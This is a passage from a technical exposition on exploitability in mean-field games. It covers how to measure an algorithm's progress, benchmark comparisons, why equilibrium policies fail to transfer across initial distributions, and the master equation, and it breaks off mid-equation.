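Moving with probability 0.5 gives the same average loss as the equilibrium, but players who stay do better than players who move, so the policy is exploitable. Exploitability measures how much a single player can gain by deviating, not how well the population does. The planner's policy from the previous section, which moves 45% of the players, lowers the average loss slightly, to 0.595, but has an exploitability of 0.045.

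When the model is known, the forward and backward passes can be computed even for very large games. In *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent* (2022), Perolat, Perrin and colleagues alternated such passes on a crowd-movement game with 2.73 × 10¹¹ states, counting each combination of position, time and shared random history as a state. The run needed 5 terabytes of memory.

### An average over starting states

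Perrin and colleagues note that J is an average, weighted by μ₀, of the values of the starting states. Exploitability is therefore an average too:

E(μ₀, π) = Σ μ₀(s) · [ V₀(s) − V₀^π(s) ],

where V₀(s) is the value of the best response from s and V₀^π(s) is the value of π from s, both against the flow that π generates. The maximum can go inside the sum because backward induction finds a policy that is best from every state at once. If 80% of the two-room players start in L and everyone stays put, a player in L could gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 by moving, and a player in R could gain nothing. E is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

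Because E is an average, it can be small even when a few players make a large mistake. Suppose 99% of players start in L and 1% start in R. Everyone from R moves to L, and enough players leave L to make its final share exactly 0.6. The players from L are indifferent, so they have nothing to gain. Each player from R loses 0.8 but would have lost only 0.4 by staying, so E is 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.004.

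Perrin and colleagues consider the weighting an advantage. An earlier version of the measure looked at every possible starting state at every time, which they thought gave too much importance to states that players almost never reach. The weighting is reasonable for judging an algorithm on the whole population, but it is less reassuring for the player in R. A guarantee for every player needs a uniform bound instead of an average, and this difference matters again in finite populations.

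Exploitability also splits up over time. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s at time t and playing optimally afterwards, with the flow fixed. The amount Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, a) is what a player gives up by choosing a. Then

E(μ₀, π) = Σ μₜ(s) · πₜ(a | s) · [ Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, a) ],

summed over times, states and actions. The reason is that Qₜ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and when the terms are added along a player's path, each Vₜ₊₁ cancels against the next period's. What remains is the optimal value at the start minus the rewards actually collected. Cheng and Jaimungal (2023), in *Risk-averse mean field games*, derive the identity for a player in a finite game, and the same cancellation works here. In the row of the table with probability 0.3, the 70% of players who stay each give up 0.2, which makes 0.14.

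### Measuring an algorithm's progress

Before 2020, mean-field researchers mostly judged numerical methods by distances between distributions or between value functions. Distance to the equilibrium flow would be a good test, but that flow is usually unknown, so the available substitute is the distance between successive iterates. Laurière and colleagues describe a common version that averages the Wasserstein distance over the time steps. The Wasserstein distance measures how far mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. If an algorithm converges, the averaged distance goes to zero.

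The converse fails, because an algorithm may take small steps even when it is far from equilibrium. In the two-room game starting from m = 1, for example, a method might shift its forecast only a thousandth of the way toward the flow that the latest best response generates. Its forecast for L then goes from 1 to 0.999, so it has nearly converged by the distance test, but the exploitability of the corresponding policy is 0.797.

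In each round of fictitious play, players compute a best response to the average of all the flows so far, and the new flow then joins the average. The new flow in round j has a weight of 1/j, so the average hardly moves after a few hundred rounds, whether or not it is near an equilibrium. Changes in the policy can also be misleading, because a game can have several best responses to the same flow, and an algorithm's policies may keep changing after its flow has settled.

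Averaging stops the endless switching described in the previous section. Starting from m = 1, the averaged share in L is 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, and later averages stay close to 0.6 because each round can shift them by less. The exploitability of the averaged policies is 0.8, 0.1, 0.089, 0.1 and 0. The rise from 0.089 to 0.1 shows that even a good algorithm need not improve in every round.

Perrin and colleagues proved a smoother result for a continuous-time version of fictitious play, where the averaging happens gradually. In monotone games whose transitions do not depend on the crowd, exploitability at learning time t satisfies

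dE/dt ≤ −E/t.

Multiplying by t and rearranging shows that t · E never increases, so E falls at least as fast as 1/t. For the ordinary round-by-round version, they only conjectured a slower rate of 1/√t. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) proves that rate for continuous games that have a potential, when the newest best response in round k has weight 2/(k + 2).

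Their experiments included a game of 15 time steps on a beach with 100 positions and a bar, where players want to be near the bar but away from crowds. Exploitability fell at about the 1/t rate when players used exact best responses. It fell more slowly when they learned their best responses with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action from sampled rewards.

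Exploitability also reveals failures that may not show up in a plot of the crowd. Laurière and colleagues compared algorithms on a 13 × 13 grid divided into four rooms, with everyone starting in one corner and avoiding crowds for 40 steps. Repeated best response failed to converge, while fictitious play and online mirror descent did best. Online mirror descent adds up its estimates of each action's value over all rounds and gives every action some probability, with more for actions with higher totals (a "softmax"). A version of fictitious play with softmax responses improved faster at first and then stalled, probably because a softmax with a fixed amount of randomness can't get close to a true best response.

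### Does a small value mean that the crowd is nearly right?

In some games it does. Suppose the reward is a private part plus a crowd part equal to minus the share of the population in one's state, and the crowd does not affect transitions. Let π* be an equilibrium policy from μ₀ with flow μ*, and let π be any policy, with flow μ. The deviator's best gain against μ is at least the gain from using π*, so

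E(μ₀, π) ≥ J(μ₀, π*; μ) − J(μ₀, π; μ).

Against μ*, no policy beats π*, so

0 ≥ J(μ₀, π; μ*) − J(μ₀, π*; μ*).

Now add the two lines. The private rewards cancel, as they did in the uniqueness proof. A player who uses π* has distribution μ*ₜ whatever the others do, so the crowd part of J(μ₀, π*; μ) is −Σ μ*ₜ(s) · μₜ(s), and the other three terms work the same way. The result is

E(μ₀, π) ≥ Σ [ μₜ(s)² − 2 · μₜ(s) · μ*ₜ(s) + μ*ₜ(s)² ] = Σ [ μₜ(s) − μ*ₜ(s) ]²,

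summed over states and times. Exploitability is at least the summed squared distance to the equilibrium flow. Perolat and colleagues prove that the same combination of four J terms has a fixed sign in every monotone game, but the sign alone gives no distance. The distance comes from the strength of the crowd aversion.

In the two-room game from m = 1, the policy with probability 0.3 ends with 70% of the population in L, compared with 60% at equilibrium. The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, below the policy's exploitability of 0.14. Because the squared distance is at most the exploitability, any policy with an exploitability of 0.02 or less must end within ten percentage points of the equilibrium split.

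Low exploitability guarantees less about the distance to equilibrium when the crowding penalty is weaker. Suppose players can move without penalty and each loses only 0.01 times the share of players in their room. If everyone starts in L and stays there, each player loses 0.01 and a deviator would lose nothing, so E is 0.01. The equilibrium splits the crowd in half, which is about as far from this policy as an equilibrium of the game could be. The inequality still holds, but with a factor of 0.01 in front of the squared distance. It therefore gives an upper bound of 0.01/0.01 = 1 on the squared distance, when the true value is 0.5.

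A small exploitability means that no one can gain much by switching to another policy, but it doesn't by itself determine how the population is distributed. Cheng and Jaimungal point out that, without strong assumptions, an approximate equilibrium need not be close to any exact one, even when the exact one is unique. An exploitability of 0.01 may be good enough for recommending a policy that people will stick to, but it isn't good enough for predicting how many people will be in each room.

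### No common scale

Exploitability also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the rewards in the last example by 100 raises the exploitability to 1, although the game has the same equilibria and the policy is just as far from them. Perrin and colleagues warn that the absolute value is not meaningful for this reason, and recommend comparing it with a reference point, such as the exploitability of the algorithm's initial policy.

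The ratio therefore depends on the reference policy. In the two-room game from m = 1, moving with probability 0.3 has 17.5% of the exploitability of staying put, but 140% of the exploitability of moving with probability 0.5. Dividing by the total reward is no better, because adding a constant to every reward changes the total but not the exploitability. Exploitability can be safely compared only between policies in the same game from the same μ₀, since changing μ₀ changes the flow and therefore the whole calculation.

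### Estimated best responses give only a lower bound

Exploitability contains a maximum over all policies. If a computer can't find the true maximum, it uses the best policy it can find instead. The resulting number is too low, assuming the computer calculates the flow and the rewards exactly, so the policy being evaluated looks closer to equilibrium than it is.

Poker researchers met this problem in no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets and the game tree is too large for an exact best response. The method in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) is local best response. It uses the program's known strategy to work out the probability of each hand that the program could hold. Then it looks one action ahead, assumes that both players merely check until the end, and picks the action with the highest estimated value. This crude opponent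 was enough. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), it beat strong programs by more than 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is what a player loses by folding every hand. (The two players alternate between paying the big blind and half of it, so folding costs three quarters of one on average.)

Reinforcement learning offers a more general substitute. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains an agent to exploit the policy and treats the amount of training required as a sign of the policy's strength. Training the exploiter can take longer than training the policy. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), which studies games with continuous actions, a training run on a sequential game took under 4 hours and estimating its exploitability took up to 12. Some runs with larger models took 24 hours.

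For mean-field games, Laurière and colleagues describe both a learned best response and a shortcut that needs less computation, which replaces the maximum over all policies with a maximum over a finite set, such as the policies from earlier rounds. The shortcut can greatly underestimate exploitability. Suppose an algorithm for the two-room game starting from m = 1 has tried moving with probability 0 and then 0.2, and its current policy moves with probability 0.3. Against the current flow, with 70% in L, the earlier policies have expected losses of 0.70 and 0.66, and the current policy has an expected loss of 0.64. No earlier policy improves on the current one, so the shortcut gives an exploitability of zero or slightly less, although the true value is 0.14. By this test, an algorithm that approaches the equilibrium from one side will always appear to have converged.

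### From exploitability to an optimisation problem

Equilibria are the policies with zero exploitability, so we could look for them by minimising exploitability, but it may not be differentiable at an equilibrium. In the two-room game starting from m = 1, the equilibrium probability of moving is 0.4. The slope of exploitability jumps from −1.2 just below this probability to 0.8 just above it, because the best deviation switches from moving to staying.

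Exploitability can also have several separate minima. If movement is free and each player earns the share of the population in their room, then moving from L with probability p ≤ 1/2 has an exploitability of p(1 − 2p). This is zero at p = 0, rises to 0.125 at p = 0.25 and returns to zero at p = 1/2, and the pattern repeats up to p = 1. A method that always moves downhill ends at p = 0 if it starts from 0.2, and at p = 1/2 if it starts from 0.3.

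*MF-OMO* (2022) replaces exploitability with a smoother function that avoids solving a best response at every step. Its unknowns are the share dₜ(s, a) of the population that is in state s and takes action a at time t, a value yₜ(s) for each state, and a gap zₜ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action. The objective adds up three things:

- the squared errors in the forward equation, including any mismatch between d₀ and μ₀
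- the squared errors in the Bellman equation, where each state's value should equal the action's immediate reward plus the expected next value plus the gap z
- the sum of zₜ(s, a) · dₜ(s, a), which charges the population for taking actions that have a gap.

The objective is zero exactly at the equilibria, even without monotonicity or uniqueness. Its last part is the earlier formula that splits exploitability over time. If d is the true flow of a policy π, and y and z come from the true best-response values, both kinds of squared error are zero and the objective equals E(μ₀, π). Every ε-equilibrium therefore gives a point where the objective is at most ε.

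The reverse direction is weaker. If an algorithm reduces the objective to ε², the resulting policy has an exploitability of at most C · ε + ε², where the constant C depends on the game. The bound depends on ε, the square root of the objective, because the objective squares errors in the forward equation, so an error of 0.01 adds only 0.0001. C can be large. For the two-room game, the formula in *MF-OMO* gives about 160, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 requires reducing the objective to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. When the crowd affects transitions, C also grows exponentially with the number of periods. These are worst-case bounds, so it is sensible to compute the policy's exploitability directly, which takes one more forward and backward pass.

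If rewards and transitions are smooth enough functions of the distribution, gradient descent that starts close enough to an equilibrium approaches the set of equilibria, and exploitability goes to zero. How close it must start depends on the game and isn't known in advance. Starting near different isolated equilibria finds each of them, which earlier methods that assumed a unique equilibrium could not do. When rewards are linear in the distribution and the crowd does not affect transitions, as in the two-room game, solving finitely many linear programs finds an equilibrium exactly.

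### Minimising exploitability directly

Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, tried minimising exploitability directly. Their method, MF-PSO, keeps a swarm of candidate policies, each stored as a table of scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. In every round it computes each candidate's exploitability, then moves the candidate partly in its previous direction, partly toward the best position it has found so far, and partly toward the best position any candidate has found. The search uses no gradients, so corners in the exploitability function are not a problem, but it needs a separate exploitability calculation for every candidate in every round.

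The benchmark covers stationary games, including crowd avoidance, rock-paper-scissors, an epidemic and two beach bars where players like crowds. It also generates random games in which the crowd's effect is either added to the base transition and reward values or multiplied by them. The table gives the mean final exploitability over ten random games of each type.

| Method | 5 states, 5 actions; transitions added, rewards multiplied | 5 states, 5 actions; both multiplied | 25 states, 10 actions; both added | 25 states, 10 actions; transitions multiplied, rewards added |
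|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.00095 | 0.00021 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.00033 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| MF-PSO | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

Magnino and colleagues conclude that MF-PSO outperforms fictitious play but takes more computation. In the random games, this holds in only one column of the results. MF-PSO did best on the small games that were hardest for the other methods and worst on the larger ones, probably because it has to search over 250 scores instead of 25. The larger games seem easy for methods that use best responses, since even plain repetition nearly solves them. Under the benchmark's guidelines, a game that plain repetition solves in a few rounds is too easy to justify more complex methods.

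They also find that online mirror descent typically reaches the lowest exploitability, especially in cyclic games like rock-paper-scissors, but needs careful tuning. Its poor results on the random games are more consistent with the need for tuning than with the low exploitability. Fictitious play converged even in games that are not monotone, where no theorem guarantees convergence. The averages combine exploitabilities from games with different scales, so a few games can dominate them. For repeated best response in the first column, the standard deviation is 3.30, twice the mean.

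In a stationary game, exploitability uses the distribution that stays constant under the policy. It doesn't depend on μ₀ if every policy has exactly one such distribution, as Magnino and colleagues assume. In the repeated two-room game, the policy of staying put violates this assumption because it leaves every split of the players unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy's exploitability is 0 if 51% of the players are in L. If 80% are there, its exploitability is 4.64, because each of them could gain 5.8 by leaving.

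## Why an equilibrium for one starting distribution fails for another

Zero exploitability from one initial distribution guarantees very little about any other. In the two-room game, staying put is an equilibrium if half the players start in L, but its exploitability is 0.32 if 80% start there and 0.8 if everyone does. Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* that most papers on mean-field games compute a policy for only one μ₀, which they consider a strong limitation in practice. In an evacuation, for example, a policy computed for one initial distribution could steer people into a jam if they start somewhere else.

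### Why one initial distribution seemed enough

The usual justification is the one given earlier for population-blind policies, and it is sound under its assumptions. Players who know μ₀ and correctly anticipate the others' policy can foresee the whole flow, so they don't need to observe it.

Economists distinguish an oblivious equilibrium, in which players ignore the current states of the others, from a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which they can react to them. With ten players the difference matters, because a room that is usually half empty may fill by chance, and only players who can see this will avoid it. *On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (2019) notes that the difference shrinks as the number of players grows, because the population's movement becomes deterministic.

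Habits from single-agent problems, where μ₀ hardly matters, probably contributed too.

All of these arguments assume that the population starts from μ₀. They don't cover a policy computed before μ₀ was known or from a bad estimate of it, or a shock that moves the population off its predicted path partway through. Such a shock is equivalent to a change of initial distribution, because the remaining periods form a shorter game that starts from an unexpected distribution. Common noise causes these shocks repeatedly, so with common noise even a correct μ₀ is not enough to predict the flow.

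### The clock stands in for the crowd

A population-blind policy is a table with an entry for each state and time. When an algorithm computes an equilibrium, it fills the entry for state s and time t with an action that is best if the population distribution is μₜ at time t and follows the equilibrium flow afterwards. The policy therefore uses time as a substitute for the distribution, which works along the flow from μ₀ because each time corresponds to one known distribution. From another initial distribution, the population at time t can differ from μₜ, so the action in the table may no longer be best.

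In the repeated two-room game with a discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium from m = 0.8 has 36.25% of the players in L leave in the first period, and nobody moves after that. Now suppose that the population uses this policy but starts with 51% in L, where nobody has a reason to move. Under the policy, 36.25% of the players in L still leave in the first period, which puts 32.5% of the population in L and 67.5% in R, and nobody moves after that. A player who stays in R then loses 0.675 in every period, for a discounted total of 6.75. Moving to L would reduce this total to 3.45, including a one-time penalty of 0.2 for the move. The policy's exploitability from this start is about 2.3, although it is an exact equilibrium from m = 0.8.

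In other games, the correct entries for two starting distributions can be opposites. Perrin and colleagues describe players who want to spread out evenly along a line. A player in the middle should go right if most of the population starts on the left, and left if most of it starts on the right. The table has only one entry for "in the middle at time 0", so it can't be correct for both starts. Choosing a direction at random doesn't help much, since half of the players in the middle would walk into the crowd in either case.

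There are far too many initial distributions to compute a separate equilibrium for each in advance. *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games* (2026) instead trains a neural network to take an initial distribution μ₀ and a final cost and return the players' value function in the corresponding equilibrium. This treats the equilibrium as a function of μ₀, but someone must still supply the correct μ₀ before play begins.

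### States that nobody occupies

The flow from μ₀ also leaves parts of the table unconstrained, which is why the two-room equilibria for m = 1 and m = 0 allow any action in the empty room. Guo and Laurière recover a policy from a flow by dividing the share of the population that is in a state and takes a given action by the total share in that state. If nobody is there, the division is 0/0, and they allow any action probabilities. The optimality condition doesn't constrain the policy there either, because a bad action violates it only if some players take it.

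For example, three equilibrium policies for m = 1 move players out of R with probabilities 0, 0.4 and 1. All three produce the same observable behavior when everyone starts in L. If everyone starts in R instead, their exploitabilities are 0.8, 0 and 1.2.

An obvious remedy is to require a policy to be optimal from every state, including empty ones. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of an equilibrium started from a given distribution. In the two-room game with m = 1, the requirement selects the policy under which players in R stay.

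However, this policy has an exploitability of 0.8 when everyone starts in R, and the requirement rules out the policy with an exploitability of zero. The definition compares actions in R against the flow from m = 1, so it finds the best action for a single player in R when everyone else started in L, not what a whole population should do there. Höfer and colleagues distinguish this kind of equilibrium from a Markov perfect equilibrium of the mean-field game, which must be optimal for every time, state and population distribution.

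### Starting from a different split

In the two-room game, we can calculate exactly how much players lose when the initial distribution is wrong. Let m be the share of the population that starts in L. Under the equilibrium policy for m = 1, players in L move with probability 0.4 and players in R stay, so the share in L afterwards is 0.6m.

A player in L then loses 0.6m by staying and 0.2 + (1 − 0.6m) = 1.2 − 0.6m by moving, so staying is better by 1.2(1 − m) for any m below 1. The policy makes 40% of the players in L move, so a player who starts there gains 0.48(1 − m) on average by deviating.

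A player in R loses 1 − 0.6m by staying and 0.2 + 0.6m by moving. Moving is better by 0.8 − 1.2m if this is positive, which happens when m is below 2/3. Weighting the two gains by the shares of players who start in each room gives

E = 0.48 · m(1 − m) + (1 − m) · max(0, 0.8 − 1.2m).

| Share starting in L | Share in L afterwards | Average gain from deviating, if starting in L | Gain from deviating, if starting in R | Exploitability |
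|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | nobody starts there | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.384 | 0.56 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | nobody starts there | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When m is slightly below 1, the only mistake is that too many people leave L. When m is below 2/3, R also becomes so crowded that players there should move to L, but the policy keeps them in R. Small errors in m do little harm. If an estimate of m = 1 is off by one percentage point, the exploitability is less than 0.005.

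A transferred policy is not necessarily worse for the population. From m = 0.9 it gives an average loss of 0.575, slightly less than the 0.58 of the true equilibrium, because it leaves 54% of the players in L, close to the planner's optimum of 55%. But the players who are supposed to leave L would do better to stay, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

Perrin and colleagues measure transfer with a matrix. They compute an equilibrium policy for each of several initial distributions, then record its exploitability when both the population and the deviating player start from each of the others. This is the same matrix for the two-room game, with an extra policy in the last row:

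| Probability of moving from L and from R | Equilibrium from | Exploitability from m = 1 | From m = 0.8 | From m = 0.5 | From m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0 | m = 1 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 and 0 | m = 0.8 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 0 | m = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 0.4 | m = 0 | 0.8 | 0.525 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | m = 1 and m = 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.08 | 0 |

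The matrix isn't symmetric. The policy for m = 1 has an exploitability of 0.22 when the players start evenly split, but the policy for an even split has an exploitability of 0.8 when everyone starts in L. The distance between the two initial distributions is the same in both cases, so distance alone can't determine the exploitability.

### Two starts that need different policies

For some pairs of initial distributions, no single population-blind policy is an equilibrium for both. In those cases, choosing a different population-blind equilibrium policy or training one on several initial distributions at once cannot fix the failure.

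From m = 1, every equilibrium policy moves players out of room L at time 0 with probability 0.4, but from m = 0.8 the probability must be 0.25. A population-blind policy depends only on the player's own state and the time, which are the same in both cases, so it has to use the same probability for both.

A compromise policy is exploitable from both starts. If players in L move with probability 0.35 and players in R stay, then 65% of the population ends up in L when m = 1. Staying there costs 0.65 and moving costs 0.55, so the exploitability is 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065. When m = 0.8, only 52% end up in L. Staying costs 0.52 and moving costs 0.68, so the exploitability is 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.16, or about 0.045. Raising the probability towards 0.4 lowers the exploitability for m = 1 and raises it for m = 0.8. Training cannot remove this trade-off unless the policy gets an additional input that differs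 between the two starts.

By contrast, the policy in the last row of the matrix is an equilibrium from both m = 1 and m = 0, although these initial distributions are as far apart as possible. From m = 1, the equilibrium condition restricts only what players in L do, and from m = 0, only what players in R do, so one policy can satisfy both. But the same policy has an exploitability of 0.08 from an even split, where both rooms have players and nobody should move.

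### A bound on the damage

In many games we can bound how exploitable an equilibrium becomes under a new starting distribution without solving the game again. Let π be an equilibrium from μ₀, with flow μ, and suppose the population uses π but starts from μ₀′, which produces the flow μ′. Let ‖μ₀′ − μ₀‖ be the L1 distance, the sum over states of |μ₀′(s) − μ₀(s)|. This is twice the share of players we'd have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

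Assume that the crowd doesn't affect transitions and that rewards are L-Lipschitz in the distribution, so changing the distribution by an L1 distance of d changes any reward by at most L · d. Let T be the number of periods in which players receive a reward that depends on the crowd.

1. The two flows stay close. Both populations have the same probabilities of going from one state to another, so a surplus of players in one state can cancel against a shortage in another, but the total difference can't grow. At every time t, ‖μ′ₜ − μₜ‖ is at most ‖μ₀′ − μ₀‖.
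2. The value of any given policy changes little. A player who starts in state s and uses that policy moves in the same way against either flow, and each of the T rewards differs by at most L‖μ₀′ − μ₀‖. The total therefore changes by at most TL‖μ₀′ − μ₀‖.
3. The gain from deviating increases by at most twice this amount, since the best response may earn more than before and π may earn less.
4. Against the old flow, the gain from deviating was zero in every state where μ₀ put players. Exploitability is an average of these gains, none of which can be negative, and it was zero. In states that were empty under μ₀ the gain can be positive. Let G be the largest such gain against the old flow.

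Averaging over μ₀′ gives

E(μ₀′, π) ≤ 2TL‖μ₀′ − μ₀‖ + G · μ₀′(states empty under μ₀).

The first term arises because π depends on time instead of the current population distribution, and the second arises because the equilibrium conditions under μ₀ don't constrain every entry of π. Only states that are empty at time 0 under μ₀ matter for the second term, because a player who starts in an occupied state and uses π can reach only states that the old population also reached.

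In the two-room game, T is 1 and the constant L is 0.5, because a change in one room's share counts twice in the L1 distance. If the starting distribution changes from everyone in room L to a share m there, the distance is 2(1 − m). If players in room R stay, G is 0 and the bound is 2(1 − m), which is 0.2 at m = 0.9 and 1 at m = 0.5. The true values are 0.043 and 0.22. If players in room R all move, G is 0.4 and the bound increases by 0.4(1 − m). With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, the same argument works with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

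The bound is loose, but it implies that a small error in μ₀ causes a small exploitability, provided the policy was an exact equilibrium to begin with. An approximate equilibrium can have low exploitability despite a large mistake in a state where few players start. In the earlier example with 99% of players in L and 1% in R, everyone in R moves to L, and the exploitability is only 0.004. If the players start evenly split, the same policy has an exploitability of 0.52.

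### Where the bound doesn't apply

The Lipschitz assumption is common. Höfer and colleagues make it for both the running and the final costs in their uniqueness result for short games. But it excludes a popular model of crowd aversion, the reward −log μ(s), which Perrin and colleagues use in both of their experiments and Magnino and colleagues use in a grid divided into four rooms. The slope of the logarithm becomes infinite as the share approaches zero, so no finite L works for all distributions. For example, if the share in a cell falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the distribution changes by an L1 distance of about 0.002, but the reward for being in that cell rises by 6.9.

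If every cell always holds at least a share c of the population under both flows, we can take L = 1/(2c). When c is one in a thousand, L is 500 and the bound is unlikely to be useful, though the policy may still transfer reasonably well.

The assumption about transitions matters more. Suppose that, in the epidemic model of Guo and Laurière, a healthy person who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.9 times the infected share, and infected people recover with probability 0.3 in each period. Keeping one's distance lowers a person's reward by 0.1 per period, and being infected lowers it by 1. If nobody is infected at the start, socialising carries no risk, so everyone socialises in equilibrium.

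If 1% of the population starts infected and everyone keeps the same policy, the infected share rises to 1.6% after one period, 9.6% after five and 50% after ten. The L1 distance between the two flows grows from 0.02 to 0.99, so the first step of the proof fails. Well before the tenth period, each healthy person would gain by keeping their distance. A small error in μ₀ has therefore produced a badly wrong policy, and the equilibrium computed from an uninfected population does not reveal this.

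### When a policy does transfer

The simplest case is a game in which neither rewards nor transitions depend on the population. Magnino and colleagues include one in their benchmark, a walk along seven cells in which the reward rises with the cell number. Such a game is a Markov decision process, and L is zero, so the first term of the bound disappears. The second term can still matter if the policy is bad in states that were empty under μ₀. In such a game, a policy that is optimal from every state is an equilibrium from every initial distribution.

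Interaction doesn't always prevent transfer, however. In another of their games there are two states, switching between them costs C, and each player loses α times the share of the population in their own state in each period. Switching can save at most α per period, or α/(1 − γ) in total. If C is larger than that, the crowd still affects how much players lose, but staying is the only best response to every possible crowd, so it is an equilibrium from every μ₀. In the repeated two-room game, where α is 1 and γ is 0.9, moving costs 0.2 and would have to cost more than 10 for staying to always be the best response.

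*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that population-independent policies can perform well over several initial distributions only if the equilibrium policy is the same for all of them, which it equates with having no interactions. This seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but interactions make the equilibrium policy vary only if the crowd changes the best action. In the costly-switching game, players interact but the crowd doesn't change the best action, so the equilibrium policy doesn't vary with the initial distribution.

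Even when an equilibrium depends on the initial distribution, its policy may still be an equilibrium for nearby starts. In the one-shot two-room game, staying put is an equilibrium for every m between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, suppose an equilibrium policy prescribes a single action in every state at every time, and this action is strictly better than the alternatives. If rewards and transitions change continuously with the population distribution, a small enough change in μ₀ changes the value of each action only slightly. The prescribed actions remain the best, so the exploitability stays exactly zero.

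An equilibrium in which players must randomise has no such margin, because they randomise only between equally good actions, and a slight change in the crowd usually makes one of those actions better. This is why the exploitability of the policy for m = 1 starts rising as soon as m falls below 1.

In some games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, players react only to the population's average position, so an equilibrium for one initial distribution can also be an equilibrium for another with the same average.

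Finally, if a policy and its flow are an equilibrium from μ₀, then the part from time n onwards is an equilibrium from μₙ, the distribution that the flow reaches at time n. Otherwise, some player could gain by deviating after time n. A player who started from μ₀ could then follow the original policy until time n and make the same deviation, which would contradict the equilibrium from μ₀. Perrin and colleagues use this fact in a proof.

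In the repeated two-room game, the equilibrium from m = 0.8 reaches 51% in L after one period. If a population starts at 51% and uses the policy from time 1 onwards, it stays put, which is an equilibrium. If it uses the policy from time 0 instead, its exploitability is 2.3, as calculated earlier. In a game with a finite horizon, the policy from time n onwards is an equilibrium from μₙ only for the periods that remain. A population that starts from μₙ with the full number of periods is playing a longer game and may need a different policy.

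### Stationary equilibria depend on the start too

A stationary equilibrium has a time-independent policy, so it does not use time to predict the population's distribution. But the policy is still computed assuming that this distribution is always μ̄. Solving for μ̄ avoids choosing μ₀ only by assuming that the population has already settled down.

If the population doesn't start at the stationary distribution, the best response generally depends on time, even when the reward and transition functions don't, because the reward for a given state and action changes as the crowd moves. Laurière and colleagues illustrate this with crowd motion. People who leave a common starting point for a destination, while trying to avoid one another, need to respond to a crowd that changes at every step. A stationary policy is optimal only against the distribution at which the crowd would eventually settle.

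This problem persists in the repeated two-room game, because a population that stays put keeps its initial split instead of drifting towards μ̄. Now suppose that in every period, after players decide whether to move, each has a 10% chance of being put in a room at random. If nobody moves voluntarily, an uneven split fades over time, and the only stationary distribution is 50:50. Staying put is a stationary equilibrium at that distribution.

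Suppose 80% of players start in L and everyone follows the same policy. The share in L falls to 77%, then 74.3%, and takes 33 periods to get below 51%. L is the worse room throughout that time. A player who moves to R once and then stays there avoids about 1.79 in discounted crowding losses at a cost of 0.2, a net gain of about 1.59. The exploitability is therefore at least 0.8 × 1.59, or about 1.27. The population does converge to μ̄, but the policy isn't an equilibrium from this starting distribution, because players in L gain by leaving before the mixing evens out the rooms.

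Laurière and colleagues also describe a compromise, which keeps the time-independent policy but replaces the flow with a single discounted average,

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ μₜ,

where the sum runs over all times t and the flow starts from μ₀. This average retains some memory of the initial distribution. In the example with mixing, if everyone stays put, the average share in L is about 66% from m = 0.8 and 50% from m = 0.5. Players who respond to the average will want to leave L in the first case but not in the second, so an equilibrium of this kind again belongs to a particular μ₀. It is also a best response only to the average, and not to the crowd that players actually meet in each period.

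## One policy for every starting distribution: the master equation and the master policy

A population-blind policy fails from a new starting distribution because it uses the time as a proxy for where the crowd is. If players can observe the crowd, one policy could cover different starting distributions, with players leaving room L with probability 0.4 when everyone is there and 0.25 when 80% are. This works in the two-room game and in every game where each starting distribution has only one equilibrium flow, but it can fail when there are several.

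The theory behind the repair came from a different problem, showing that the equilibria of N-player games approach the mean-field equilibrium as N grows. Lions worked out an approach in lectures at the Collège de France. Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions (2015) turned it into theorems in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*.

### The value as a function of the crowd

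In a game with N similar players, a player's equilibrium value depends on the time, the player's own state and the distribution of the others, but not on which other player is in which state. Lasry and Lions guessed that this remains true as N goes to infinity. The value is then a single function U(t, s, μ), the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a player in state s when the population distribution is μ and everyone plays the equilibrium. (These works use costs instead of rewards.) The equation for U is called the master equation.

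It is easiest to read with finitely many states and continuous time, the setting of Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*. A player in state s chooses the rate a(z) of jumping to each other state z, which costs L(s, a) per unit of time. The crowd adds a running cost F(s, μ) and a final cost G(s, μ). Rearranged slightly, the master equation is

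−∂U/∂t = F(s, μ) + min over a of { L(s, a) + Σ a(z) · [U(t, z, μ) − U(t, s, μ)] } + Σ μ(y) · a\*(y, z) · D(y, z)U,

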